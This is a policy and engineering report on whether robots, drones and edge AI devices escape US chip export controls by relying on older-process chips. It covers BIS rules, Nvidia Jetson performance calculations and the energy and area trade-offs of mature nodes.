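# Do Robots, Drones and Edge AI Escape Chip Export Controls by Using Older-Process Chips?

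## Background: process nodes, chip controls and what a robot computes

Export controls are rules that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them, mainly targeting China, to the chips that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models and to the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

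BIS wrote these controls mainly with data centres in mind, where thousands of large processors work together. Robots, drones and cars also run AI, but on a small computer inside the machine, using a processor called an edge chip. Most of the other chips in these machines come from old production lines, so many people conclude that the controls cannot reach these machines. That may be right, but the conclusion combines several claims, and definitions of an "old" chip differ.

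### Process nodes

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, under layers of metal wiring. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm or 5 nm, and a smaller number means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area.

The length in a node's name used to be a real measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article by the journalist Samuel K. Moore in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, traces it to two dimensions: gate length, the space between the two ends of a transistor, and metal half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were about equal, and chipmakers cut both by about 30% with each generation. This shrank each transistor to about half its previous area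 (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so every new node put about twice as many transistors on the same silicon.

In the mid-1990s the two lengths stopped matching because chipmakers shortened the gates faster than everything else. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name. In 2011 Intel moved to FinFETs, transistors with a thin upright fin of silicon, and named the node 22 nm, although the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. On a 5 nm chip, one gate sits 48 nm from the next and the wires are 36 nm apart. Companies also name their nodes differently. According to the reference site WikiChip, Intel's 10 nm process is comparable to what other manufacturers sell as 7 nm.

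The node number is worthless as a measurement, but it still works as a rough ranking. A 7 nm phone processor holds about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, far more than a 28 nm one. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who was leading an effort to replace the system, therefore overstated things a bit when he told Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning". Much of the industry never moved to 7 nm. GlobalFoundries, a large chip manufacturer, gave up on it in 2018, and one of its vice-presidents argued to Moore that the newest nodes matter to only a few makers and a limited number of customers.

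Mature nodes are processes of 28 nm or older, and leading-edge nodes are 5 nm or newer. The processes in between, roughly 16 nm to 7 nm, have no settled name, so this report calls them "middle nodes". They cause most of the confusion about robots because people commonly call them older, while US law treats them as advanced.

The legal line dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added the term "advanced-node integrated circuits" to the regulations. For logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), the category begins at 16/14 nm and includes every middle node as well as the leading edge. US law therefore treats 16 nm chips as advanced, even though the process is more than ten years old.

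A chip's process node describes how a factory made it and does not indicate how fast it is. Most Chinese buyers can import most advanced-node chips without a licence, including ordinary smartphone processors. A drone said to run on "an older chip that the rules don't cover" could therefore be using a chip from a 40 nm line or a 7 nm one.

### Where the controls act

BIS can intervene at five points.

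- Sale of finished AI chips: on 7 October 2022 BIS announced that sellers would need a licence to send China processors above set performance limits, or computers that contain them.
- Chipmaking for Chinese designers: on 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, must carry out on its customers.
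- Chipmaking equipment: the October 2022 rule also restricted the tools that advanced-node factories need, and BIS lengthened the list in October 2023 and December 2024.
- Remote use of data centres: under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed state.
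- End use: in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS renewed its list of military end users, organisations to which an exporter may sell certain civilian-and-military goods only with a licence.

The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened it in 2020 to cut off Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the world's largest, depended heavily on US equipment and had to stop making Huawei's chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis also covers the December 2024 rules, which went much further. A chipmaking tool from any country may now fall under US control if it contains a single chip made with US equipment.

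The controls have different triggers. Performance triggers the rules on finished chips and on remote use. BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 800. The remote-use rule starts above 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group of them, far beyond any single robot. The process node triggers the equipment rules and is the starting point for the foundry rule, under which a foundry must presume that an advanced-node logic chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can rebut that presumption. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule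 also left foundries with fewer ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. End-use controls depend on the buyer and the purpose, so they can apply even to slow, older chips.

The boundary between mature and advanced nodes is hard to police for chipmaking equipment. CSIS distinguishes tools useful only for advanced nodes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps from China as a whole, from a much larger set that serves both old and new nodes. BIS keeps this larger set only from particular users and uses. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom CSIS quotes, argue that most of the tools for 7 nm and even 5 nm production could plausibly work on a 28 nm line, so a buyer can claim to want them for mature chips. Controls aimed at advanced chips can also cover older equipment. One commenter on the October 2022 rule pointed out that a clause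 on depositing tungsten described machines that factories had used at 90 nm and above for more than two decades, and BIS rewrote it. Mature-node technology in general stays open to China, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

US chip controls change often. In August 2025 BIS approved the sale to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for AI chips. The remote-use rule then tightened controls instead, targeting a practice that many lawmakers had called a loophole. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes this practice, in which Chinese companies rent time on US chips in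 Southeast Asian data centres. The remote-use rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

### What a robot computes

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the computing parts in several kinds of robot. A humanoid robot has a high-performance on-board computer, often more than one, plus a processor for AI and several microcontrollers, which are small, cheap processors that each run one control task. A factory arm needs much less, typically an industrial controller and a separate safety controller. A wheeled warehouse robot has a navigation computer and motor controllers. The primer follows the industry's international association in not counting drones and self-driving cars as robots, but their computing has much the same layers. The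 speeds below are typical orders of magnitude and vary from machine to machine.

Motor control is the lowest layer of a robot's computing. The turning force of an electric motor depends on the current in its coils. A microcontroller measures that current, compares it with the target, and adjusts the power supply to correct any difference, thousands of times a second. Each correction must be finished on time but takes little computation. A microcontroller that runs at 100 million clock cycles a second and updates the motor 10,000 times a second has 10,000 cycles for each update, and often needs only a few hundred. Most of these microcontrollers are made on mature nodes.

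The next layer up keeps the machine balanced and tracks its position. It combines readings from joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which detects tilt and acceleration, to estimate how the body is moving, then calculates how hard each motor should push. It repeats this hundreds of times a second or more. On a small drone, a microcontroller usually does this work alone. A humanoid has about 20 to 30 joints that all affect one another, so the calculation usually runs on general-purpose processor cores. These may be part of a system-on-chip, a single chip that combines such cores with AI accelerators and sensor connections.

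Perception uses camera images and other sensor data to work out what is around the robot and where. Neural networks now do most of this, and they need a lot of arithmetic because they run at about the rate the cameras deliver images, tens of times a second. A modest object detector needs roughly 10 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is 0.3 trillion operations a second for one camera and 1.8 trillion for six. Manufacturers rate edge chips in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, but real programs rarely reach the rated peak, so designers want chips rated well above what the work requires. Perception usually runs on a graphics processor or a neural accelerator, either in the system-on-chip or beside it.

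The learned policy is a neural network that turns what the robot perceives into movements. A policy that only makes a four-legged robot walk can be small enough for an ordinary processor core. A vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into arm movements, may have billions of parameters, the numbers set in training. The chip has to fetch all of them from memory on every pass. With 3 billion parameters of one byte each and ten passes a second, that is 30 gigabytes a second of memory traffic for the parameters alone. Memory speed can therefore limit such a robot as much as the processor does. These models run on the robot's most powerful edge chip.

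The top layer is slow planning, such as breaking "clear the table" into steps or deciding what to do when the door is locked. A large language model or something like it may do this every few seconds or less often. Because a short delay does little harm, the planner can run in a data centre and communicate with the robot by radio. A drone can't rely on a remote planner if someone is jamming its radio link.

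Most of the chips in a humanoid robot are made on mature nodes, since it has motor controllers all over its body and only one or a few main computers. But nearly all of the arithmetic happens in the edge chip, and neither fact settles whether an edge chip made on an older process could do the job. VerWey writes that off-the-shelf microelectronics already offer more than enough computing power for most current robots. Even if that is true, off-the-shelf parts include both 40 nm microcontrollers and 5 nm phone processors, so it doesn't show that older processes are enough.

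### What "escape" can mean

If a Chinese company builds a good delivery robot without any US rule getting in its way, there are at least three possible explanations, and policymakers should care which one is true.

Mature nodes may be enough for this robot. If so, controls on advanced-node factories and their tools won't keep it from getting chips, and adjusting the performance limits won't help. The US government could restrict the robot's chips only through end-use controls, or by restricting the kind of chip that is also used in washing machines.

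The edge chip may instead be an advanced-node chip that falls below the legal limits. The robot then depends on a few foundries that US rules already reach, and it escapes the controls only because BIS has chosen not to restrict such chips. BIS could quickly lower the limits, though this would be costly because similar chips go into phones and cars.

Or China may be able to make adequate chips itself, at whatever node. Limits on sales and on foreign foundries would then do little to hold back the robot's maker, and the controls on chipmaking equipment would account for nearly all of any effect. That effect would depend on how many such chips Chinese factories can make, at what cost, and whether robot makers have to compete with data centres for them.

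These explanations can overlap. If mature nodes are enough, China can very probably supply itself, because so much mature-node technology is open to it. But China's ability to supply itself would not show that mature nodes are enough, because Chinese factories might make good robot chips at 7 nm while a 28 nm version remained too slow or power-hungry. The answer may also differ between machines, since a chip that can handle a drone following a vehicle may not be enough for a humanoid folding laundry.

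No single kind of evidence answers the whole question. The text of the rules can establish only which edge chips need a licence on a given date. Chip engineering can provide rough estimates of the speed and battery life a designer gives up on an older process, which bears directly on whether mature nodes are enough. The conclusions from a laboratory test depend on the process node of the processor used, though people tend to take a robot model running on a small board as proof that old chips will do. If the board's processor was made on an 8 nm line, the test supports the claim that chips below the export-control limits suffice, but not the claim that 28 nm chips do.

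Cars provide a long record of chip use in real traffic, but a car can power and cool a processor that would drain a drone's battery in minutes. The chips in commercial robots show what engineers choose when they can buy freely, not necessarily what they need, because a company may choose a 5 nm part for its software or price when an older one would have worked. Parts from the wreckage of Russian weapons are better evidence of what a determined military can get under sanctions, though investigators see only recovered weapons. Customs and procurement records can add quantities, prices and routes, but they miss whatever smugglers hid, and a customs code does not normally record the node.

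Estimates of Chinese chip production, which help show whether China can supply itself, are inferred from equipment purchases and dismantled products. Information on where companies train their robots' AI also matters, because a robot whose onboard chips all fall outside the controls could still get its skills from a policy that its makers trained on controlled chips in a data centre.

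## What the export rules cover, tested against the chips used in robots

US export law gives every product a classification, which largely determines whether a seller needs a licence. Goods on the control list carry a code. In 4A994, the 4 stands for computers and the A for physical goods. A lowercase letter after the code identifies a paragraph of the entry. AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Codes in the 990s, such as 3A991 and 4A994, cover goods under much lighter control. Anything that fits no entry is classified as EAR99, a catch-all named after the Export Administration Regulations.

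### The limits in 3A090

The entry sets limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The density limits cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together to replace one large chip. Under the text the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, a chip is controlled if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

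| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A further paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked memory that data-centre chips use and Jetson-type robot computers do not.

For robots, a note to the entry matters more than most of these numbers. It excludes from both paragraphs any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and that its maker does not design or market for data centres. A robot chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the entry just as a server chip does, although the seller may be able to use a licence exception. One such exception, Notified Advanced Computing, lets a seller ship to China after notifying BIS in advance.

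The process node matters in 3A090 only through the definition of density, because BIS counts only the area of silicon with non-planar transistors, meaning FinFETs and their successors. A 28 nm chip with planar transistors has no countable area, so the density limits cannot sensibly apply to it, but the limit of 4,800 on total processing performance still does.

BIS (2023) gave the entry this form in October 2023, after receiving 43 responses to the first version, issued a year earlier. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the original. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

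Chips that fall outside 3A090 but are rated at 8 TOPS or more go into 3A991.p. BIS created that code in October 2022, along with 4A994.l for computers and boards that contain such chips. Both codes carry only anti-terrorism controls, so a seller needs a licence to send these goods to Iran or North Korea but not to an ordinary customer in China. The 2023 rule made both codes eligible for a licence exception for consumer communications devices.

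### The sums for Nvidia's robot modules

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, each built around a system-on-chip. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) counts every processing unit on it at its theoretical peak, and if the total differs between bit lengths, the seller must use the highest. In BIS's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both give a TPP of 4,800.

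Nvidia's product page rates the Orin NX at 100 TOPS, but the usual figure has been 157 since a 2025 software update let the module run faster. Nvidia rates the newer Thor-generation T4000 and T5000 in FP4 TFLOPS (trillions of 4-bit floating-point operations per second) instead.

| Module | Advertised peak | TPP at face value | TPP if the peak assumes sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 8GB | 40 TOPS | 320 | 160 |
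| Orin NX 16GB | 100 TOPS | 800 | 400 |
| Orin NX 16GB, faster mode | 157 TOPS | 1,256 | 628 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 TOPS | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| T4000 | 1,200 FP4 TFLOPS | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| T5000 | 2,070 FP4 TFLOPS | 8,280 | 4,140 |

Even at 157 TOPS, the Orin NX has a total processing performance of only 1,256. No row of 3A090.a or 3A090.b begins below 1,600, so it would be outside them even if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The Thor modules are harder to classify. At face value, the T4000 has exactly 4,800, which meets the threshold, and the T5000 has 8,280. If those numbers were right, both modules would be controlled AI chips, whatever use Nvidia sold them for.

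These figures are probably too high by a factor of two because of sparsity. Engineers can set many of the numbers in a trained neural network to zero without losing much accuracy, and recent Nvidia processors can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, two in every group of four. Skipping half the work doubles the rated peak speed, but BIS counts only the dense rate, the speed without skipping. If Nvidia's 2,070 includes the doubling, the dense figure is 1,035 and the TPP is 4,140, which is 660 below the limit. The module's general-purpose processor cores also count, but they would add only tens of TPP, so the total would still be well below the limit.

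Nvidia doesn't state on its product page whether the Thor figures assume sparsity. The best evidence comes from a related product, the DRIVE AGX Thor Developer Kit, a Thor computer for cars with a similar advertised peak. In its compliance guide, Nvidia (2025) classifies this kit under 4A994.l. At a TPP of about 8,000, the kit would belong in 4A090 even though it is sold for cars. So unless Nvidia has misclassified a flagship product in a public document, it must be counting a TPP below 4,800, which is consistent with the dense rate. At that TPP, the data-centre note excludes the chip from 3A090 because it is for cars. Another note in the entry then excludes the computer containing the chip from 4A090, leaving it in 4A994.l.

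Both parts of that reasoning are necessary. A TPP of 4,140 is high by the standards of 3A090, and a chip with that score would have to be larger than about 2,590 square millimetres to fall below the lowest density limit (4,140 ÷ 1.6). The T4000, with a TPP of 2,400, would have to be larger than 1,500. Chipmaking machines can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, so no single piece of silicon could be that large. If Nvidia marketed either module for servers, it would need a licence to sell it in China. The robot version is exempt because of its stated purpose, which is consistent with Nvidia's product page, where Jetson Thor is described as a platform for humanoid robotics. But a buyer could in principle put a few hundred of the modules in a rack, and nothing in the chip would prevent it.

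If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the other view and counted the T5000's TPP as 8,280, the consequences for Nvidia would be smaller than they once were. Nvidia could use the Notified Advanced Computing exception or apply for a license under the January 2026 policy. Under that policy, BIS reviews applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory speed. The T5000 is well within those limits, but the conditions are awkward for a mass-market robot part. An independent US laboratory must test every shipment, at least by sampling, and sales to China can't exceed half of the volume sold to US customers. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, so a module shipped to China directly from a factory elsewhere in Asia would still face a presumption of refusal.

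### The codes Nvidia publishes

Nvidia's classifications for its other robot and car computers are scattered, and some are old. Nvidia (2023) lists the DRIVE AGX Orin kit, its previous generation for cars, under 4A994.L, the same code as Thor. Some older codes come from replies on the company's developer forum. When christopher.wallwork asked about the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial in *Jetson ECCN codes*, the reply was 5A992.c, and Lourens got the same code for the Jetson Nano kit. That code covers mass-market products with encryption, and it reflects a module's security features more than its AI speed.

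A third thread, *ECCN for Drive AGX*, contradicts the compliance guide. A user, hfkou, asked for the codes for the DRIVE AGX Xavier and Orin kits, and the reply gave EAR99 for both. The thread is undated, but BIS only created 4A994.l in October 2022, so the reply probably either predates that paragraph or came from someone who had not caught up with it. The December 2023 guide is the better source for Orin. None of these codes is a BIS ruling; Nvidia says on its lookup page that they are its own classifications and offers no warranty that they are correct.

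| Code | Nvidia products | Ordinary buyer in China | Known military buyer in China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A994.l | DRIVE AGX Thor and Orin kits | no licence | licence | licence, normally refused |
| 5A992.c | Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, Jetson Nano kit | no licence | licence | licence, normally refused |
| EAR99 | DRIVE AGX Xavier kit, by the forum reply | no licence | no licence under the military end-user rule | licence if the customs code is on a Russia list |

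Nvidia clearly expects to sell these products in China. Its guides for both DRIVE kits include the Chinese safety certificate that an importer needs, and the distributor Arrow lists a version of the Jetson kit for a group of regions that includes China (*Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*). An ordinary Chinese robot company can therefore buy Nvidia's most powerful robot computer without a licence.

### Military buyers in China, and Russia

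For goods below the 3A090 limits, whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on who the buyer is. The military end-user rule, section 744.21 of the regulations, requires a licence when a seller knows, or has reason to know, that certain goods are going to a military user or a military use in China. Military users include the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and any organisation whose work supports the military, such as a university laboratory that develops guidance for army drones. The rule applies even to organisations that are not on BIS's list of military end users.

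Since 2020 the rule has covered goods classified under 3A991, 4A994 and 5A992. A Jetson or DRIVE computer with one of those codes needs a licence if it is going to a Chinese military laboratory, but not if it is going to a warehouse-robot company in the same city. This rule does not cover EAR99 products, so it matters whether the forum reply or the compliance guide classifies the Orin kit correctly.

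Sellers generally need a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods, to a foreign organisation on the Entity List. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, has been on the list since December 2020. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more, but it suspended the change after a truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed drone maker's separately incorporated subsidiary isn't automatically covered.

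The military end-user rule depends on what the seller knows. It may work quite well when a Chinese defence company places a large order directly. But Nvidia's smallest current kit, the Orin Nano Super, sells for $249, and a distributor who ships a few of them to an address in Shenzhen learns almost nothing about where they will end up.

A chip's performance, purpose and process node make almost no difference for exports to Russia, so a 90 nm microcontroller and a T5000 are both effectively barred. Since February 2022 a seller has needed a licence to send Russia anything in the electronics, computing or telecommunications parts of the control list, including the least restricted codes, and BIS normally refuses. The agency later added lists of ordinary goods by customs code, such as processors, which brings in many EAR99 items. The foreign direct product rule applies many of these controls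 to foreign-made goods.

Nvidia's own terms go a little further than the law. Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a reseller's page that prices the kit at $5,429, carries a notice that Nvidia prohibits sale to Russia, Belarus and any organisation on the Entity List, and that the kit is not for military products. A seller's notice binds only those who choose to respect it, but the export controls apply by law even to an old chip in a Russian drone. If the chip reached the factory from a US-controlled source, somebody broke the rules or evaded them.

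### The foundry rule

A Chinese company that designs its own robot chip orders it from a foundry, usually in Taiwan if it wants a process of 16 nm or newer, and the January 2025 foundry rule governs that order. The rule binds two kinds of company, front-end fabricators and outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* defines a front-end fabricator as the foundry that creates the circuits on the silicon wafer, and an OSAT company as one that packages and tests the finished chip.

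Both kinds of company must presume that any logic chip a foundry makes at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, whatever its actual performance. A 10 TOPS vision chip for a delivery drone has a TPP of 80, one-sixtieth of the limit, but if it is made on one of these processes, the foundry must still presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The same applies to a Chinese carmaker's driving chip.

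In the text the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in 2025, the foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways.

- A trusted designer vouches for the chip. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized", the foundry may rely on its datasheet for TPP and density. Authorized designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and no parent company in China, so a Chinese company can't be one.
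- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

A foundry is not allowed to rely on a Chinese robot company's word about a chip, even if the company provides an honest datasheet.

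A modest edge chip of the kind used in robots will almost always fall under the ceiling of 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the density of its process. At about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7 nm phone processor, 30 billion transistors would take 300 square millimetres, several times the size of a typical phone chip. At 16 nm the density is nearer 30 million, so the chip would need about 1,000 square millimetres, which is more than a chipmaking machine can expose at once. The packaging condition is harder for a Chinese designer to meet, because the foundry or a company on BIS's approved list has to do the work, even if a packaging plant near the designer's own factory would be cheaper.

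In November 2026, BIS cut back the ways to overcome the presumption. A Korean trade-press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), describes a sharp cutback in the approved-packager route, which foundries had used to handle orders from third countries quickly. According to the report, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may lose business. Although the measure is aimed at data-centre chips, some of the cost will fall on designers of small chips who have no interest in data centres.

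Only foundries and packaging companies have to apply the presumption. Once a chip is legitimately on the market, a distributor selling it uses the ordinary 3A090 calculations.

### What applies in December 2026

BIS set the current TPP and density limits in October 2023. The November 2026 rule changed many related provisions, but Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes no new limits. A seller now needs a licence to export 3A090 and 4A090 goods to China and the other countries that BIS covered before the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

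A Chinese company can't avoid the AI-chip rules by buying through a foreign office. After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, sellers asked BIS whether an older restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that it did. The restriction requires a licence for sales to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the buyer is. It doesn't apply to computers classified under 4A994.l.

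Until 31 December 2026, which is weeks away, a qualifying chip designer in Taiwan or an allied country counts as authorized without applying to BIS for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this deadline back from April. After that date, a designer must have applied to count as authorized, and the status expires 180 days after the application. This may affect small edge-chip companies outside China more than it affects Nvidia.

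The rules treat the same chip very differently depending on who designed it. For example, a 12 nm vision chip rated at 40 TOPS has a TPP of 320. If an American company owns the design, it can sell finished chips to an ordinary robot maker in Shenzhen without a licence, because the sales rule depends on performance and purpose, and this chip is far below the performance limits. If the robot maker owns the design and orders the chip from TSMC, the process node triggers the foundry rule, and TSMC must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. Switching to a Chinese factory doesn't avoid the controls either, because the equipment rules restrict the tools a factory needs to make 12 nm logic.

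At 28 nm, the foundry presumption no longer applies and China can buy most of the tools. The sales rule doesn't change, so a 28 nm server processor with a TPP above 4,800, if anyone built one, would still need a licence for China. The robot maker could therefore avoid the node-based rules by redesigning its chip for an older process, but the chip would be slower or larger, or would drain the battery faster.

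## What is lost by making an AI chip on an older process

A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and lowers the energy each one uses when it switches. For decades, it also made each transistor cheaper. A robot chip moved back to 28 nm needs much more area and moderately more energy, but its cost per transistor may be no higher.

### Energy per operation

A circuit uses energy mainly by charging and discharging its transistors and wires. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge held per volt) times the square of the voltage. In the scaling model from *FFT, FMM, and Multigrid on the Road to Exascale* (2018), a 16 nm circuit has 0.42 times the capacitance of a 45 nm circuit and runs at 0.86 times the voltage. The same calculation should therefore take about a third of the energy at 16 nm (0.42 × 0.86² = 0.31).

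Published energy figures for individual operations are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The 45 nm figures in the table come from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz and are reproduced in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) by Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. The 28 nm figure is from *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020). The 7 nm figures are Google's, as cited in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026). The 16 nm row is the 45 nm row multiplied by the model's factor of 0.31.

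| Node | 32-bit integer addition | 32-bit floating-point multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 0.1 pJ | 3.7 pJ |
| 28 nm | 0.063 pJ | – |
| 16 nm (model) | 0.031 pJ | 1.1 pJ |
| 7 nm | 0.03 pJ | 1.31 pJ |

The model's 16 nm estimates are probably too low, since they are about the same as the 7 nm figures. An addition takes about half as much energy at 7 nm as at 28 nm.

Neural networks mostly need multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites 0.390 pJ for an 8-bit multiply-add at 28 nm. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports 0.246 pJ from a detailed simulation of a 5 nm-class circuit. That is only 1.6 times better, but the 5 nm circuit does 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is harder than integer arithmetic. A fair guess is that moving from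 28 nm to 5 nm cuts the energy per multiply-add by a factor of two to three.

Memory access and wiring have improved less. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarises Google's comparison of 45 nm with 7 nm. The average operation became 2.6 times more efficient, but on-chip memory access became only 1.3 to 2.4 times more efficient, and sending a signal along a given length of wire became less than twice as efficient.

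The energy needed to access ordinary external memory hardly changed for years. Horowitz's 45 nm table gives 640 pJ to read 32 bits, or 20 pJ per bit. *Dataflow Aware Mapping of Convolutional Neural Networks Onto Many-Core Platforms* (2020) assumes 21 pJ per bit for a 28 nm chip, and *Data Gravity* gives about 20 for a 7 nm chip. The energy has since fallen because of better memory chips and shorter connections, not because of the processor's node. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a module of LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones, that delivers 51 gigabytes a second for 3 W, or about 7 pJ per bit.

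At that rate, fetching one 8-bit number from external memory takes about 59 pJ, roughly 150 times as much as the 28 nm multiply-add that uses it. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 10 to 100 pJ per operation for whole data-centre accelerators, compared with 0.1 to 5 pJ for the arithmetic alone. A chip that repeatedly accesses external memory therefore gains little from a newer node.

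### Area and cost

The loss in area is much larger. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, fitted a formula to the datasheets of thousands of processors:

transistors = 4.99 billion × D^0.877, where D is the chip's area in square millimetres divided by the square of the node in nanometres.

The formula gives a 100 mm² chip 0.8 billion transistors at 28 nm, 2.2 billion at 16 nm, 9.3 billion at 7 nm and 17 billion at 5 nm. The 7 nm and 5 nm figures are extrapolations, although the 7 nm figure matches the density of real phone processors.

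The arithmetic units take up little of this space. A chip rated at 100 TOPS needs about 50,000 multiply-add units if it runs at a billion cycles a second, since each multiply-add counts as two operations. At the 45 nm areas that Dally lists, an 8-bit multiplier and a 32-bit adder together occupy 419 square micrometres, so all 50,000 would fit in 21 square millimetres. Most of the rest is used for wiring, control and the memory that supplies the units with data. On-chip memory has shrunk slowly. McLellan reports that at 7 nm it was about a fifth as dense as ideal scaling from 65 nm would have made it.

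A chip may cost less on an older process. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Device Scaling* reports that cost per transistor has been rising below 22 nm, partly because factories have to pattern some layers twice. Estimates like this are rough because they depend on confidential wafer prices. But a small camera chip probably costs no more to make at 28 nm than at 7 nm, and the designer's up-front costs are much lower. The comparison is different for a large chip, which may not fit on one piece of silicon if made on the older process.

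### How much of the progress came from the process

Between 2012 and 2023, the peak speed of Nvidia's processors on neural networks rose from about 4 TOPS to 4,000. Dally splits this gain into four factors: about 16 from shorter number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do a whole matrix calculation at once, 2 from skipping zeros, and only 2.5 from moving from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm one. This split probably understates the contribution of the process, since matrix instructions need many more multipliers and a denser process made room for them.

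Still, design alone can greatly improve efficiency. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm data-centre chip from 2015, delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the Nvidia K80, a graphics processor of the same period, according to *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017). The TPU passes data through a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. According to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*, each number fetched from memory is used more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. The gap between two 7 nm chips was smaller. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that Nvidia's A100 drew 30% to 90% more power than Google's later TPU, and attributes part of the difference to the TPU's larger on-chip memory.

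Fuchs and Wentzlaff reached nearly the opposite conclusion for other kinds of chip. They estimated how much of each chip's performance its transistors should account for and credited the rest to design. Bitcoin-mining chips improved 510-fold, with better transistors multiplying performance by 307 and design by only 1.7. Graphics processors drew video games four to six times faster in 2017 than in 2011, but design multiplied their speed by only 0.95 to 1.44.

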